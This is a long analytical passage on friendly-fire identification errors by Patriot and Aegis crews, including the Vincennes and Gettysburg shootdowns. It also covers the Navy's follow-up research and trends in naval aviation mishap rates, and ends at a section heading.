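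Mode 5, the successor to the Mode 4 system for identifying friendly aircraft, was already in development when the task force heard a briefing on it in 2004, and American forces have since adopted it. Its more reliable exchange of signals should reduce mistakes like the one that killed the Tornado crew, but it cannot help if a transponder has lost power, as investigators suspected in that case. It would probably not have saved the F/A-18, because the battery fired at a track that did not correspond to a real aircraft. The task force had expected the shared air picture to improve as Patriot gradually became part of the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a project with European companies that was due to finish around 2015. The United States later decided not to buy MEADS, so that improvement had to come from other programs.

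The Army could check the combined effect of these changes with data from the 2026 war with Iran, when Patriot batteries again operated among many friendly aircraft. The most useful figure would be how often their computers labeled a coalition aircraft as a missile, including when nobody fired, along with the share of aircraft that the batteries positively identified. The Army could compare both figures with the results from 2003 while keeping them classified.

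## Aegis identification errors from 1988 to 2024

In the Navy's best-known identification error, in July 1988, the Aegis computers aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes had the correct height, speed and course of an approaching Iranian airliner, but the crew told their captain that a fighter was descending toward the ship. The Patriot crews that killed friendly aircrew in 2003, by contrast, trusted a computer that was wrong. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook American fighters for enemy missiles and shot one down. The Navy had published its findings on the Vincennes error within seven weeks and then studied it for years, so the Gettysburg error gives some idea of how much of that lesson the Navy retained after 36 years.

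### What Aegis does and where people decide

Aegis connects a warship's main radar, the SPY-1, to its computers, consoles and missiles. It can track many aircraft and missiles at once and share those tracks with other ships over a data link, but it does not reliably identify aircraft types. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a memo by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to do this and that identifying aircraft types remained a matter for human judgment.

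Sailors identify aircraft from the combat information center, a room of consoles inside the ship. They consider where an aircraft took off, how it is flying, whether its radar is on, whether it answers radio calls and how it replies to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. On Vincennes, one petty officer supervised identification and another, the tactical information coordinator, passed reports to the ship's leaders over an internal voice circuit. A senior air-defense officer sat beside the captain and summarized the air picture for him.

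Only the captain or his tactical action officer could authorize a launch, and firing a missile required several people to act. During the shootdown, the officer at the air-warfare console repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and a missile operator pressed another button more than 20 times while waiting for him to finish the sequence. The required steps protected against an accidental launch, but none required anyone to recheck the target's identity.

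Aegis can also apply stored rules that label a track or sound an alert automatically. One rule on Vincennes would have labeled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it was flying very high at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. The ship's data showed that no target set off the stored alerts during the engagement. An operator labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" because a written order from the regional command required that label for everything that took off from Iran.

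### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of July 3, 1988, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. It was 27 minutes late. Vincennes detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

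Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. One of his ship's two main guns had jammed, so the crew turned the cruiser hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off desks in the combat information center. Rogers kept his display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and relied on the air-defense officer beside him to follow the air threat.

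Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare what the crew remembered with what Aegis had recorded on tape.

| | What the crew reported or recalled | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | Only the code that Bandar Abbas had assigned to the airliner |
| Altitude near launch | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and climbing |
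| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Path | Turning toward USS Montgomery | A steady course inside a civilian air corridor |

Navy analysts in Dahlgren, Virginia, used the tapes to reconstruct the airliner's flight and which buttons operators had pressed. The tapes didn't store what happened at the command displays, so nobody can check what information Rogers and his senior advisers had in front of them.

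The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft climbing, and one of its sailors took it for a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. A second sailor said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of Sides correctly decided from the aircraft's path and lack of radar emissions that it was no threat, and turned his attention elsewhere. Sides had a less advanced combat system than Vincennes, but its captain had an easier task, because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying toward him.

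### How an airliner became an F-14

The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's IFF reply. The identification supervisor had a separate IFF readout that listened for replies from around one point. When he selected the airliner, that point was near the runway, and it stayed there as the aircraft flew away. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code he saw. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track, but people throughout the room heard him announce an F-14, and another operator added an F-14 tag to the large display.

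About three minutes before the launch, an officer stood up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else challenged the F-14 label.

The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator called them out whenever the circuit was free, although his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously changes or rejects information that doesn't fit. Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have read out the distance to the aircraft, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two on his screen.

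A third possibility involves track numbers. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, while Sides called it 4131. The computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. A few minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's height and speed. The tapes show that one operator on Vincennes did so for five seconds shortly before the launch, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots.

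That is close to the 445 knots some of the crew remembered for the airliner. Fogarty concluded that the track numbers had not been mixed up, because the data link never used 4131 for two aircraft. His reasoning doesn't rule out confusion over the discarded number, but the similar speeds may be a coincidence, and there is no record of what the captain's display showed.

### What the reviewers thought mattered

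The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a small text display at a console. The senior air-defense officer had such a display directly in front of him but passed on the shouted altitude reports without looking at it. The large screen also drew the air corridor as a single line, slightly west of its true center, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Rogers thought an airliner flying three or four miles off the line was unusual.

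The officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably was not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft flying toward the ship without answering could still have attacked from 13,000 feet.

What the Navy should have repaired depends on whether the mistaken reports of a descent led Rogers to fire. If they did, as Crist believed, a better display or a second person checking the altitude might have saved the airliner, but if Crowe was right that they did not, Rogers mainly needed a way to recognize airliners. Some evidence favors Crist. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, so he was still weighing the evidence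 when the reports of a descent arrived. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

Crowe's point about airliners was also sound. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, but ships there received their first message on airline schedules only five days before the shootdown. Several people on Vincennes looked at the schedule, but it was little help with a late flight. Retuning a ship's one civilian-band radio to reach air traffic control could take an hour. Some of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and those on the civilian emergency frequency did not name the flight.

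Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by Navy personnel. Crist nevertheless censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn, according to Carlucci's cover memo in the Defense Department's copy of the report. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran because its gunboats had started the fight.

### What the public learned about Vincennes

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public account with the Fogarty report and found that he had wrongly described the aircraft as flying too fast, diving, and outside its corridor. Vincennes had reported the same errors. Carlucci and Crowe released a 53-page unclassified version of the investigation on August 19, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Without that release, other crews and the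 public might have gone on believing that Rogers had faced a diving aircraft.

A longer version is now public, but with names and many technical details removed. The gaps include parts of the rules for using force, several of Aegis's stored rules, and the criteria for deciding that an aircraft was commercial. Crist promised to correct the order that labeled everything from Iran an assumed enemy. His next sentence begins to discuss the criteria for airliners, but the rest is redacted, so readers can tell that he saw a problem but not what the new criteria were.

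Fogarty also found that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. Crowe did not acknowledge this publicly until 1992. The location was politically important, but it is difficult to see how knowing it would have helped an enemy defeat Aegis.

### TADMUS

Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that the Navy redesign the displays to separate crucial information from the rest. Crist suggested a program to measure how stress affects crews during simulated battles. The Office of Naval Research then sponsored the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program.

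McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who described one of its training systems, trace the program to the Vincennes shootdown and the attack on USS Stark. Iraqi missiles hit Stark, an American frigate, in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Its crew had failed to defend the ship in time. The program's researchers had to help crews avoid both kinds of error, because a procedure that simply made people slower to fire could prevent a mistaken shootdown but leave a ship undefended in a real attack.

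In the laboratory, researchers gave air-defense scenarios to people in a simulated combat information center. They varied the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts, and recorded each team member's actions. One series of experiments simulated a five-person command team on an Aegis ship to study how teams coordinate differently as a situation changes. For example, members can ask each other for information when they have time, but busy teams do better if members pass it on without being asked.

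In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues also tested experienced officers with the Navy's existing displays, in scenarios that included the conditions Rogers had faced, peacekeeping and fighting close to shore. The displays served the officers poorly. The team then built a prototype based on two ways people reason under pressure. An expert may recognize a familiar pattern and act on it, or build an explanation that accounts for the evidence and check whether it is coherent.

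The prototype grouped the data needed for each decision, showed the evidence for competing explanations and prompted officers about required actions. For Flight 655, such a display could have listed the military airfield, the unanswered warnings and the single military IFF reply as evidence for an F-14, and the steady climb, civilian-type code, moderate speed and lack of radar signals as evidence against one. The crew had all of this information, but it was spread across several consoles and a noisy voice circuit.

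In experiments, both the new training methods and the decision aids improved performance under stress, and researchers tested the two together in the program's last two years. This is better evidence than the military usually has about a remedy, because the researchers could run similar scenarios with and without the change. But simulations can't show how often crews at sea would still misidentify an aircraft, because participants know they are being tested and nobody will die.

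The Navy clearly identified the lesson and tested possible remedies, but there is little public evidence that it made and checked a change on operational ships. Budget cuts, smaller crews and more deployments pushed the Navy toward training people aboard ship, and the TADMUS team developed a self-paced trainer for tactical decision-making. The published studies describe that trainer and a prototype display, but they don't establish how many ships received either one, or whether the Navy put an altitude trend on the large Aegis screens as Crowe had proposed.

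### A German frigate and an American drone

By early 2024, American and European warships were defending merchant ships in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. In February, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake. The missiles never reached the drone because the frigate's radar system malfunctioned, according to an account carried by the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online.

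The Hessen incident shows a similar identification problem in another navy, but not a fault in Aegis, which the ship does not use. German officials said at the time that the crew had tried and failed to identify the drone before firing. That could mean the drone wasn't sending an IFF reply, that the ship couldn't read the reply, or that the Americans had not told the Germans the drone was there. Each explanation would call for a different fix, and the first and third would involve the United States.

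A technical fault also prevented an accident that might have led to a longer inquiry. Losing the drone would have been expensive but killed nobody, and a miss was even easier to forget. The episode became public within days, so any ship bound for the Red Sea could have learned the basic warning that a friendly aircraft there might look unidentified to an allied warship. Whether Gettysburg's crew discussed it before sailing is unknown.

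### Gettysburg, December 2024

Ten months later, Gettysburg was responsible for the air defense of the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. Early on December 22, local time, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier after American strikes in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each.

The first jet's crew saw the missile launch and thought it was aimed at a Houthi drone. When it turned toward them, they ejected, and both survived. The second crew saw the explosion and accelerated while another missile followed them, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

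Almost every source of information that could have told the cruiser these were friendly aircraft was degraded that night or had been unreliable for weeks:

- Link 16, the radio data network over which aircraft and ships exchange positions and identities, had been losing its connection for weeks. It was down for about three hours earlier that evening.
- The ship's IFF equipment sometimes showed old information, failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match its data with the tracks shared by the strike group.
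- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the launches.
- The radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.

The last two items come from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which also reports that crew members had not properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command. Some watchstanders knew that IFF failed often. But a new watch took over while the jets were returning, and its operators did not know the system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

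A working IFF system should have helped prevent the shot. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, says that Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before firing and blocks the shot if it gets a valid reply. The missiles did launch, so the system presumably received no valid reply or failed to process one. If this description is correct, the safeguard cannot distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft whose reply is lost to a broken receiver, because it registers no valid reply in either case.

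People had also lost track of the plan. The briefing on the air wing's defensive mission had not gone to every unit or received full approval. When the Houthis responded to the American strikes sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object. Later, some radio calls from returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly jets had landed, so anything still flying toward the ships looked like a threat.

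Soon after the first launch, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The second missile launched about a minute after the first, so only a very fast order could have stopped it, but a slower one could still have protected the third jet.

### Seven days together

Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had entered the Red Sea on December 18, days before the shootdown, and did not take part in planning that night's mission. Earlier joint training had also been short. One strike group official told investigators that he wanted a group exercise longer than two days, because the ships had no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

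U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: a lack of combined training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is making a mistake.

The investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also recognized that other people had helped put him in that position, and said that action at several levels could have prevented the decision. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the strike group's equipment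 problems and limited proficiency.

His admission points to a problem that checks on individual systems can miss. A crew might tolerate a faulty IFF set if the ship has a reliable data link and an experienced team that knows the aircraft's plans, or a poor data link if the IFF works. Each fault looks manageable when reported separately, and nobody seems to have considered what would happen if all the backups were weak on the same night.

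### Comparing the two cruisers

The investigations of Vincennes and Gettysburg describe some of the same human errors, but the equipment failed in different ways.

| Cause | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting an attack | Warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend, and a gun battle under way | Houthi missiles and drones that night, and a belief that friendly jets had landed | Recurred |
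| Ignoring or not sharing correct information | Consoles on the ship and USS Sides showed a climbing aircraft | Others in the strike group had enough information and time to intervene | Recurred |
| Identification equipment | It worked, but an operator linked a reply to the wrong aircraft | It had known faults, which the operators on watch had not been told about | New |
| Combined training | The ship missed two planned exercises, but investigators judged it ready | The ship had spent little recent time with its strike group | Partly recurred |
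| Display design | The large screens could not show altitude | Published accounts of the investigation don't discuss it | Cannot be judged |
| Automatic labeling | Operators assigned the wrong label | It is unclear how the jets became missiles in the system | Cannot be judged |

The clearest recurring problem is that crew members did not back each other up. On Vincennes, the officer beside the captain accepted reports he could have checked in seconds, and the officer at the air-warfare console was too inexperienced and marginal to give a second opinion. Crowe recommended that someone confirm important reports before the captain fires. On Gettysburg, investigators again found that people had the necessary information but did not use it forcefully, although the Navy had trained and certified them to do so.

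Both crews' expectations also shaped how they interpreted new information. In the Vincennes case, the medical team called this scenario fulfillment. In the Gettysburg case, the investigators cited "expectation and false belief", meaning that watchstanders assumed Link 16 and IFF were working. Training can reduce this tendency but probably not remove it, because expectations are usually useful. A crew that had just faced real missiles would be foolish to ignore that attack when judging the next incoming object.

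This recurrence does not prove that TADMUS failed, because the Navy could have learned enough to make such errors rarer without eliminating them. Aegis crews have made many identification decisions since 1988, and nobody outside the Navy knows how many mistakes they caught in time. A useful error rate cannot be calculated from two shootdowns without the number of engagements and near misses.

The new lesson is more about maintenance and communication than perception. Better displays would have helped the Vincennes crew use data the ship already had. Gettysburg's operators had bad data, and nobody told them how bad it was. A conspicuous warning that IFF was unreliable might have helped them more than a better way of comparing hypotheses. The ship could also have put the fault on a checklist that each watch must review with the next.

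The Navy withheld parts of the Gettysburg report, so it is still not publicly known what the displays showed the operators. A Super Hornet preparing to land on a carrier and a cruise missile can both fly low toward the ships, but a jet in a landing pattern should generally be slower. The problem resembles Vincennes if the operators could see the speeds clearly and ignored them, but not if the system showed the wrong speeds or lost the tracks. It is also not publicly known whether a stored Aegis rule first proposed the missile label or a person entered it.

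### Fixes before the report came out

The Navy says it began repairs well before it published its findings in December 2025. Officials told reporters that they had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had introduced 15 training initiatives. They had also discovered that the IFF software problem extended beyond Gettysburg and beyond cruisers. A senior surface officer quoted by The War Zone said it existed "across the board".

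More than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so the Navy had many opportunities to notice the fault earlier. It is unclear whether other crews had reported it. If they had, the Navy failed to act on what it knew, a failure like the one that left Patriot's IFF problems unrepaired. Otherwise, the fault probably persisted because crews treated unreliable IFF as a minor problem with their own ship and never learned that other ships had it too.

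The officer said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the faulty software, so some ships were presumably still waiting for repairs nearly a year after the shootdown. He gave no public figure for how much more reliable IFF had become on the repaired ships. The funding shows that the Navy took the problem seriously, but only tests on the repaired ships could confirm that the fix works.

### Does publicity speed up correction?

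A third Navy accident is a useful comparison because the faulty controls were not secret. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, killing ten sailors. McCain is also an Aegis ship, but the faulty controls were the touch screens on its bridge, which controlled the steering and propellers.

The captain had ordered the crew to split steering and propeller control between two stations. While transferring the propeller controls, a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought he had lost steering. The crew then slowed one propeller but not the other, because the two controls were no longer linked on the screen. The uneven thrust helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. Some sailors on the bridge had come from a cruiser with different controls and had little training on these.

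The Navy published its report on November 1, 2017, just over ten weeks after the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent civilian agency, published its own investigation in 2019 and found that the design of the touch-screen system had made the crew's errors more likely. That August the Navy said it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers. Sailors had told the Navy in surveys that they wanted them.

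This sequence is some evidence that publicity helps. The published findings let mariners, journalists and an outside agency discuss the design, and anyone who visits a destroyer can see whether it has a throttle lever. But the Navy took two years to announce the change, and the survey might have produced the same answer if the reports had been secret, because the sailors already knew what the controls were like.

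The dates of publication and correction don't line up in the way a simple argument for publicity would require:

| Case | Time until findings were published | Main known response |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 47 days | Years of research, with uncertain adoption by the fleet |
| John S. McCain | 72 days | A decision about two years later to restore physical throttles |
| Gettysburg | 347 days | Software repairs and new training already under way before publication |

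Of the three cases, the one that took longest to be published had the fastest known repairs. Three cases are too few to conclude that secrecy helps, and other differences between them matter more. In the Red Sea, warships were still under attack, so a faulty IFF system threatened American pilots every night. Software is also easier to change across a fleet than bridge hardware, though testing it can take a long time. The public knew from the first day that Gettysburg had shot down an American jet, which put pressure on the Navy even while the details were secret.

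Some pressure also came from inside the air wing. According to Air Force Times, squadron mates received firsthand accounts of the shootdown, and a third party posted them on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or holding anyone accountable. The aircrew may not have known about the Navy's software work, but their frustration shows that the repairs were not visible even to people the faults had nearly killed.

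### What remains redacted

The published Gettysburg report is 152 pages long, but the Navy removed many of its conclusions, including the names of those responsible and any punishments they received. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Officials would not say what happened to others, and one told reporters he felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world".

Punishments matter less for repairing Aegis than the withheld technical conclusions, but they affect future reporting. A sailor who knows that IFF is failing may be more willing to report it if she learns that the Navy punished people for concealing faults but spared those who reported them. She may keep quiet if she hears a rumor that the Navy punished everyone on watch. She could learn from a summary without names which rule the Navy had applied.

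The Navy can also share the findings internally without publishing them. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending the report to dozens of units and commands so they could change their policies and practices. The public cannot tell whether those units received the full version, and a redacted copy might leave out the conclusions their crews need most.

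## What the naval aviation mishap rate measures

Outsiders can't calculate how often Aegis crews misidentify aircraft, but the Navy publishes the rate of serious accidents involving its own aircraft. That rate has fallen by more than 95 percent since the early 1950s. The decline seems to support the claim that a military can learn from its failures, but it doesn't necessarily show that a military learns from the failures it keeps secret, even though much of naval aviation's work is secret.

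The rate is the number of Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. A mishap is Class A if it kills someone or leaves them permanently and totally disabled, destroys an aircraft, or causes damage above a set dollar threshold, currently $2.5 million.

### From 51 mishaps to about one

Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety* gives a mishap rate of 83.3 for 1945, excluding combat, and 51.2 for 1953, when the Navy was putting its first jets on carriers. In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew, according to Rubel's *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (2010). Naval Safety Center's *Aviation3750* reports that the rate had fallen to 33.48 by 1956, though accidents still killed 406 people that year.

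The rate then fell faster. Dunn (2011), in *Six Amazing Years*, found that the Navy more than halved its rate of major mishaps between 1958 and 1963. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* gives 0.65 per 10,000 hours for 1979, or 6.5 per 100,000 hours, the modern scale. The 1985 figure in the table has the weakest source, WordDisk's *Naval Safety Center*, which is a copy of a Wikipedia article. Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with '14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015) covers the Navy's safest year on record, and Naval Safety Command's *Mishap Stats* (2026) covers the decade since.

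| Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 51.2 | Naval Safety Command |
| 1956 | 33.48 | Naval Safety Center |
| 1958–1963 | Fell by more than half | Dunn |
| 1979 | 6.5 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1985 | 3.44 | WordDisk |
| 1999–2003 | 1.89 | Naval Safety Command |
| Fiscal 2013 | 0.48 (Navy only) | Navy Times |
| Fiscal 2016–2025 | 1.00 (Navy), 2.06 (Marine Corps) | Naval Safety Command |
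| Fiscal 2025 | 1.46 (Navy), 1.40 (Marine Corps) | Naval Safety Command |

The last two rows count only accidents in flight involving aircraft with a crew.

The Navy's rate has risen in the 2020s. It had eight of these flight mishaps in fiscal 2024 and 11 in fiscal 2025, its worst rate in over a decade (Everstine, 2025, *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*). By August 25, 2026, five weeks before the end of fiscal 2026, the Navy had nine more and a rate of 1.36. The Marine Corps had five, up from three in all of fiscal 2025. In PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025), the former military pilot John Nance pointed to growing demands on the force. The Pentagon set up a task force in early 2026 to examine the rise across the services (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*).

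### How much a yearly rate varies by chance

Serious mishaps are now so rare that the yearly count varies a lot by chance. Over the past ten years, the Navy and Marine Corps have averaged a combined total of about 13 flight mishaps a year in slightly more than a million flight hours. Twelve mishaps in a million hours would be a rate of 1.2 per 100,000.

If mishaps happen independently and the underlying risk is constant, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. An average of 6.2 mishaps a year would produce 12 or more only 2.5 percent of the time, and an average of 21 would produce 12 or fewer equally rarely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average therefore runs from 6.2 to 21 mishaps a year, or about 0.6 to 2.1 per 100,000 hours.

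The upper limit is more than three times the lower one, so a single year's count can hide a large change in risk or make it look as if risk changed when it didn't. Even a fall from 12 mishaps to 6 the next year could be chance. When two equally risky years produce 18 mishaps between them, the split is at least that uneven about 24 percent of the time.

The risk has probably risen recently, but the evidence for this is also not strong. Naval Safety Command's *Mishap Stats FY25* (2025) gives the Navy's average rate over the ten years before fiscal 2025 as 0.99. At that rate, the Navy would have had about 7.5 flight mishaps in the hours it flew in fiscal 2025. It had 11, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about one year in seven. Adding the partial figures for fiscal 2026 gives 20 mishaps, compared with 14 expected at the old rate. Chance alone would produce 20 or more about 8 percent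 of the time.

Navy safety officials know that a change from one year to the next may be due to chance. When Class A mishaps rose from four in fiscal 2013 to 14 the next year, Rear Admiral Christopher Murray, who led the safety center, told Navy Times that "one year, a trend does not make." Comparing any year with a record low also exaggerates the change, since an unusually lucky year is likely to be followed by a worse one. The command's slides now include confidence limits, calculated with a Poisson model from its fiscal 2016 to 2020 figures, and a warning that a rate outside them is only an indicator. The command waits until the year is over to judge whether a change is significant.

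Chance cannot explain the mishap rate's long fall from 51.2 to 1.89. In the 1950s the Navy and Marine Corps had hundreds of serious mishaps a year, enough to measure the rate precisely.

### What brought the rate down

Some of the improvement began with changes to the carriers. On the old straight decks, a jet that missed the arresting wires could run into the aircraft parked ahead of it. An angled deck let the pilot accelerate off the side and try again. Rubel, a former naval aviator, describes an attempt during the Korean War to swap 64 Panther jets between two carriers. The decks were pitching, the weather was bad at the airfields ashore, and the jets were running out of fuel, so the pilots had to land on the carriers and wrecked many of the aircraft. Gerald Miller, then a staff officer and later a vice admiral, recalled that the Navy "started from debacles of that kind to get something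 better."

Landing aids came next. A mirror, and later lights with Fresnel lenses, showed pilots whether they were too high or too low on the approach. The Navy's crashes gave it a reason to want the mirror, the angled deck and the steam catapult, but the Christian Science Monitor credits Britain with inventing all three.

The Navy also standardized how people flew. Richard Eldridge, who later spent decades at the safety center, trained as a naval aviator in 1943 and remembered little emphasis on safety. Instructors told students to fly a maneuver a certain way "or wind up as a statistic." From the early 1960s, the Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization program (NATOPS) gave each type of aircraft a manual with common procedures. Training squadrons called replacement air groups taught pilots a particular aircraft before they joined an operational squadron. Pilots had often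 switched between types of propeller aircraft informally.

Central analysis connected accidents to these changes. In the 1950s squadrons typed a four-page report on each accident and mailed it in. The Navy trained aviation safety officers at the University of Southern California, then opened its own school in Monterey in 1965. *Gear up, mishaps down* (Dunn, 2017), a history by a retired vice admiral, titles its chapter on the safety center "the catalyst for improvement."

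Early jets were hard to fly, and the Navy ordered some of them in large numbers before it had finished testing them. By Rubel's count, 1,106 of the 1,261 F-8 Crusaders it bought had mishaps. The F/A-18 Hornet, which entered service in 1983, was much more forgiving. Rubel argues that the Navy completed its transition to jets only around 1988, when its mishap rate matched the Air Force's.

### Learning or new equipment?

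Dunn lists nearly all of these causes, along with leadership, maintenance and aviation medicine, without assigning a share to each. Their shares can't be separated precisely because the changes overlapped and some of the equipment was itself a response to accidents. For example, the Navy wanted angled decks because of accidents on carriers without them.

Timing gives a little evidence about what lowered the rate. Between 1958 and 1963 the Navy was flying some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history, so easier aircraft can't explain why its major-mishap rate fell by more than half. Procedures, training squadrons and accident analysis are strong candidates for the cause, although the new decks and landing aids must have helped too. Rubel's comparison with the Air Force suggests that equipment explains the improvement in the 1980s. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* reports that the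 rate for the whole Pentagon fell from about 4.3 to 1.5 between 1975 and the 1990s, so at least part of the later improvement was common to all the services.

The causes that investigators recorded give another clue. According to the Naval Safety Center, human error was behind about 80 percent of mishaps throughout the 50 years to 2006. Applying that share to the rates for 1956 and 2006 gives:

- Human error: from about 27 mishaps per 100,000 hours to 1.5
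- Other causes: from about 7 to 0.4

If the Navy had only bought more reliable engines and hydraulics, the human-error rate would have stayed near 27. Better training and procedures could explain its fall, but so could a deck where missing the wire no longer causes a crash, or an aircraft that is easier to land. The shares also depend on the investigators' judgment, and GAO noted that earlier studies had questioned the independence of investigators with ties to the command that had the accident.

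The 1950s reports also bear on the argument that people need confidentiality to be candid. They named the pilots, and there was no safety privilege, but the Navy promised not to use them for discipline. The mishap rate was already falling fast, so a promise not to punish may have been enough to get candid reports, at least when the readers were other aviators.

### What the carrier researchers saw

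The accident figures don't show what people on a carrier do differently. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, whose work led to high-reliability theory, studied this in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They followed USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise, under four captains in all, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of USS Theodore Roosevelt.

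They expected an organization that ran on orders, but found that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations when something looked unsafe. Nobody would punish him if he was wrong, and his superiors often congratulated him in public if he was right. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying mostly by arguing until they agreed.

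The crew also had to keep relearning the ship's work, because almost all of its members changed every 40 months or so. Rochlin and colleagues found that long-serving chief petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship, and that constant turnover spread lessons through the fleet as "sea stories." They described NATOPS and other written guidelines as a "book of historical errors," useful for avoiding actions that had gone badly before but of little help in running the whole ship well.

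The arresting gear shows how the checks worked. Before each landing, four teams in separate compartments set the four engines that control the wires, based on the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people listened on the radio circuit for a wrong number. Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings by April 1987, which required about a million settings. No aircraft was recorded as lost because of a wrong setting.

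If the crew corrected a wrong setting in time, it was not a reportable incident and nobody documented it. The researchers could therefore count the disasters the checks failed to stop, but not the mistakes the checks caught. An outsider with only the accident records could not tell whether crews made one wrong setting a month or ten a day.

Rochlin and colleagues also saw the system under strain when the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money. The ship had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The referees adjusted how they evaluated it, and the researchers thought the risks to the crew were visibly higher. Rochlin's team called the Navy a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready. The description may also fit USS Gettysburg, which sailed into combat with little practice alongside its strike group.

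The study's main limitation is that the researchers picked carriers because carriers seemed to work well, and did not compare them with ships that had more accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the units in the original studies were parts of larger organizations and did not necessarily represent the whole. Good habits on a flight deck therefore don't establish that a weapons program has them too.

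### What counts as a mishap

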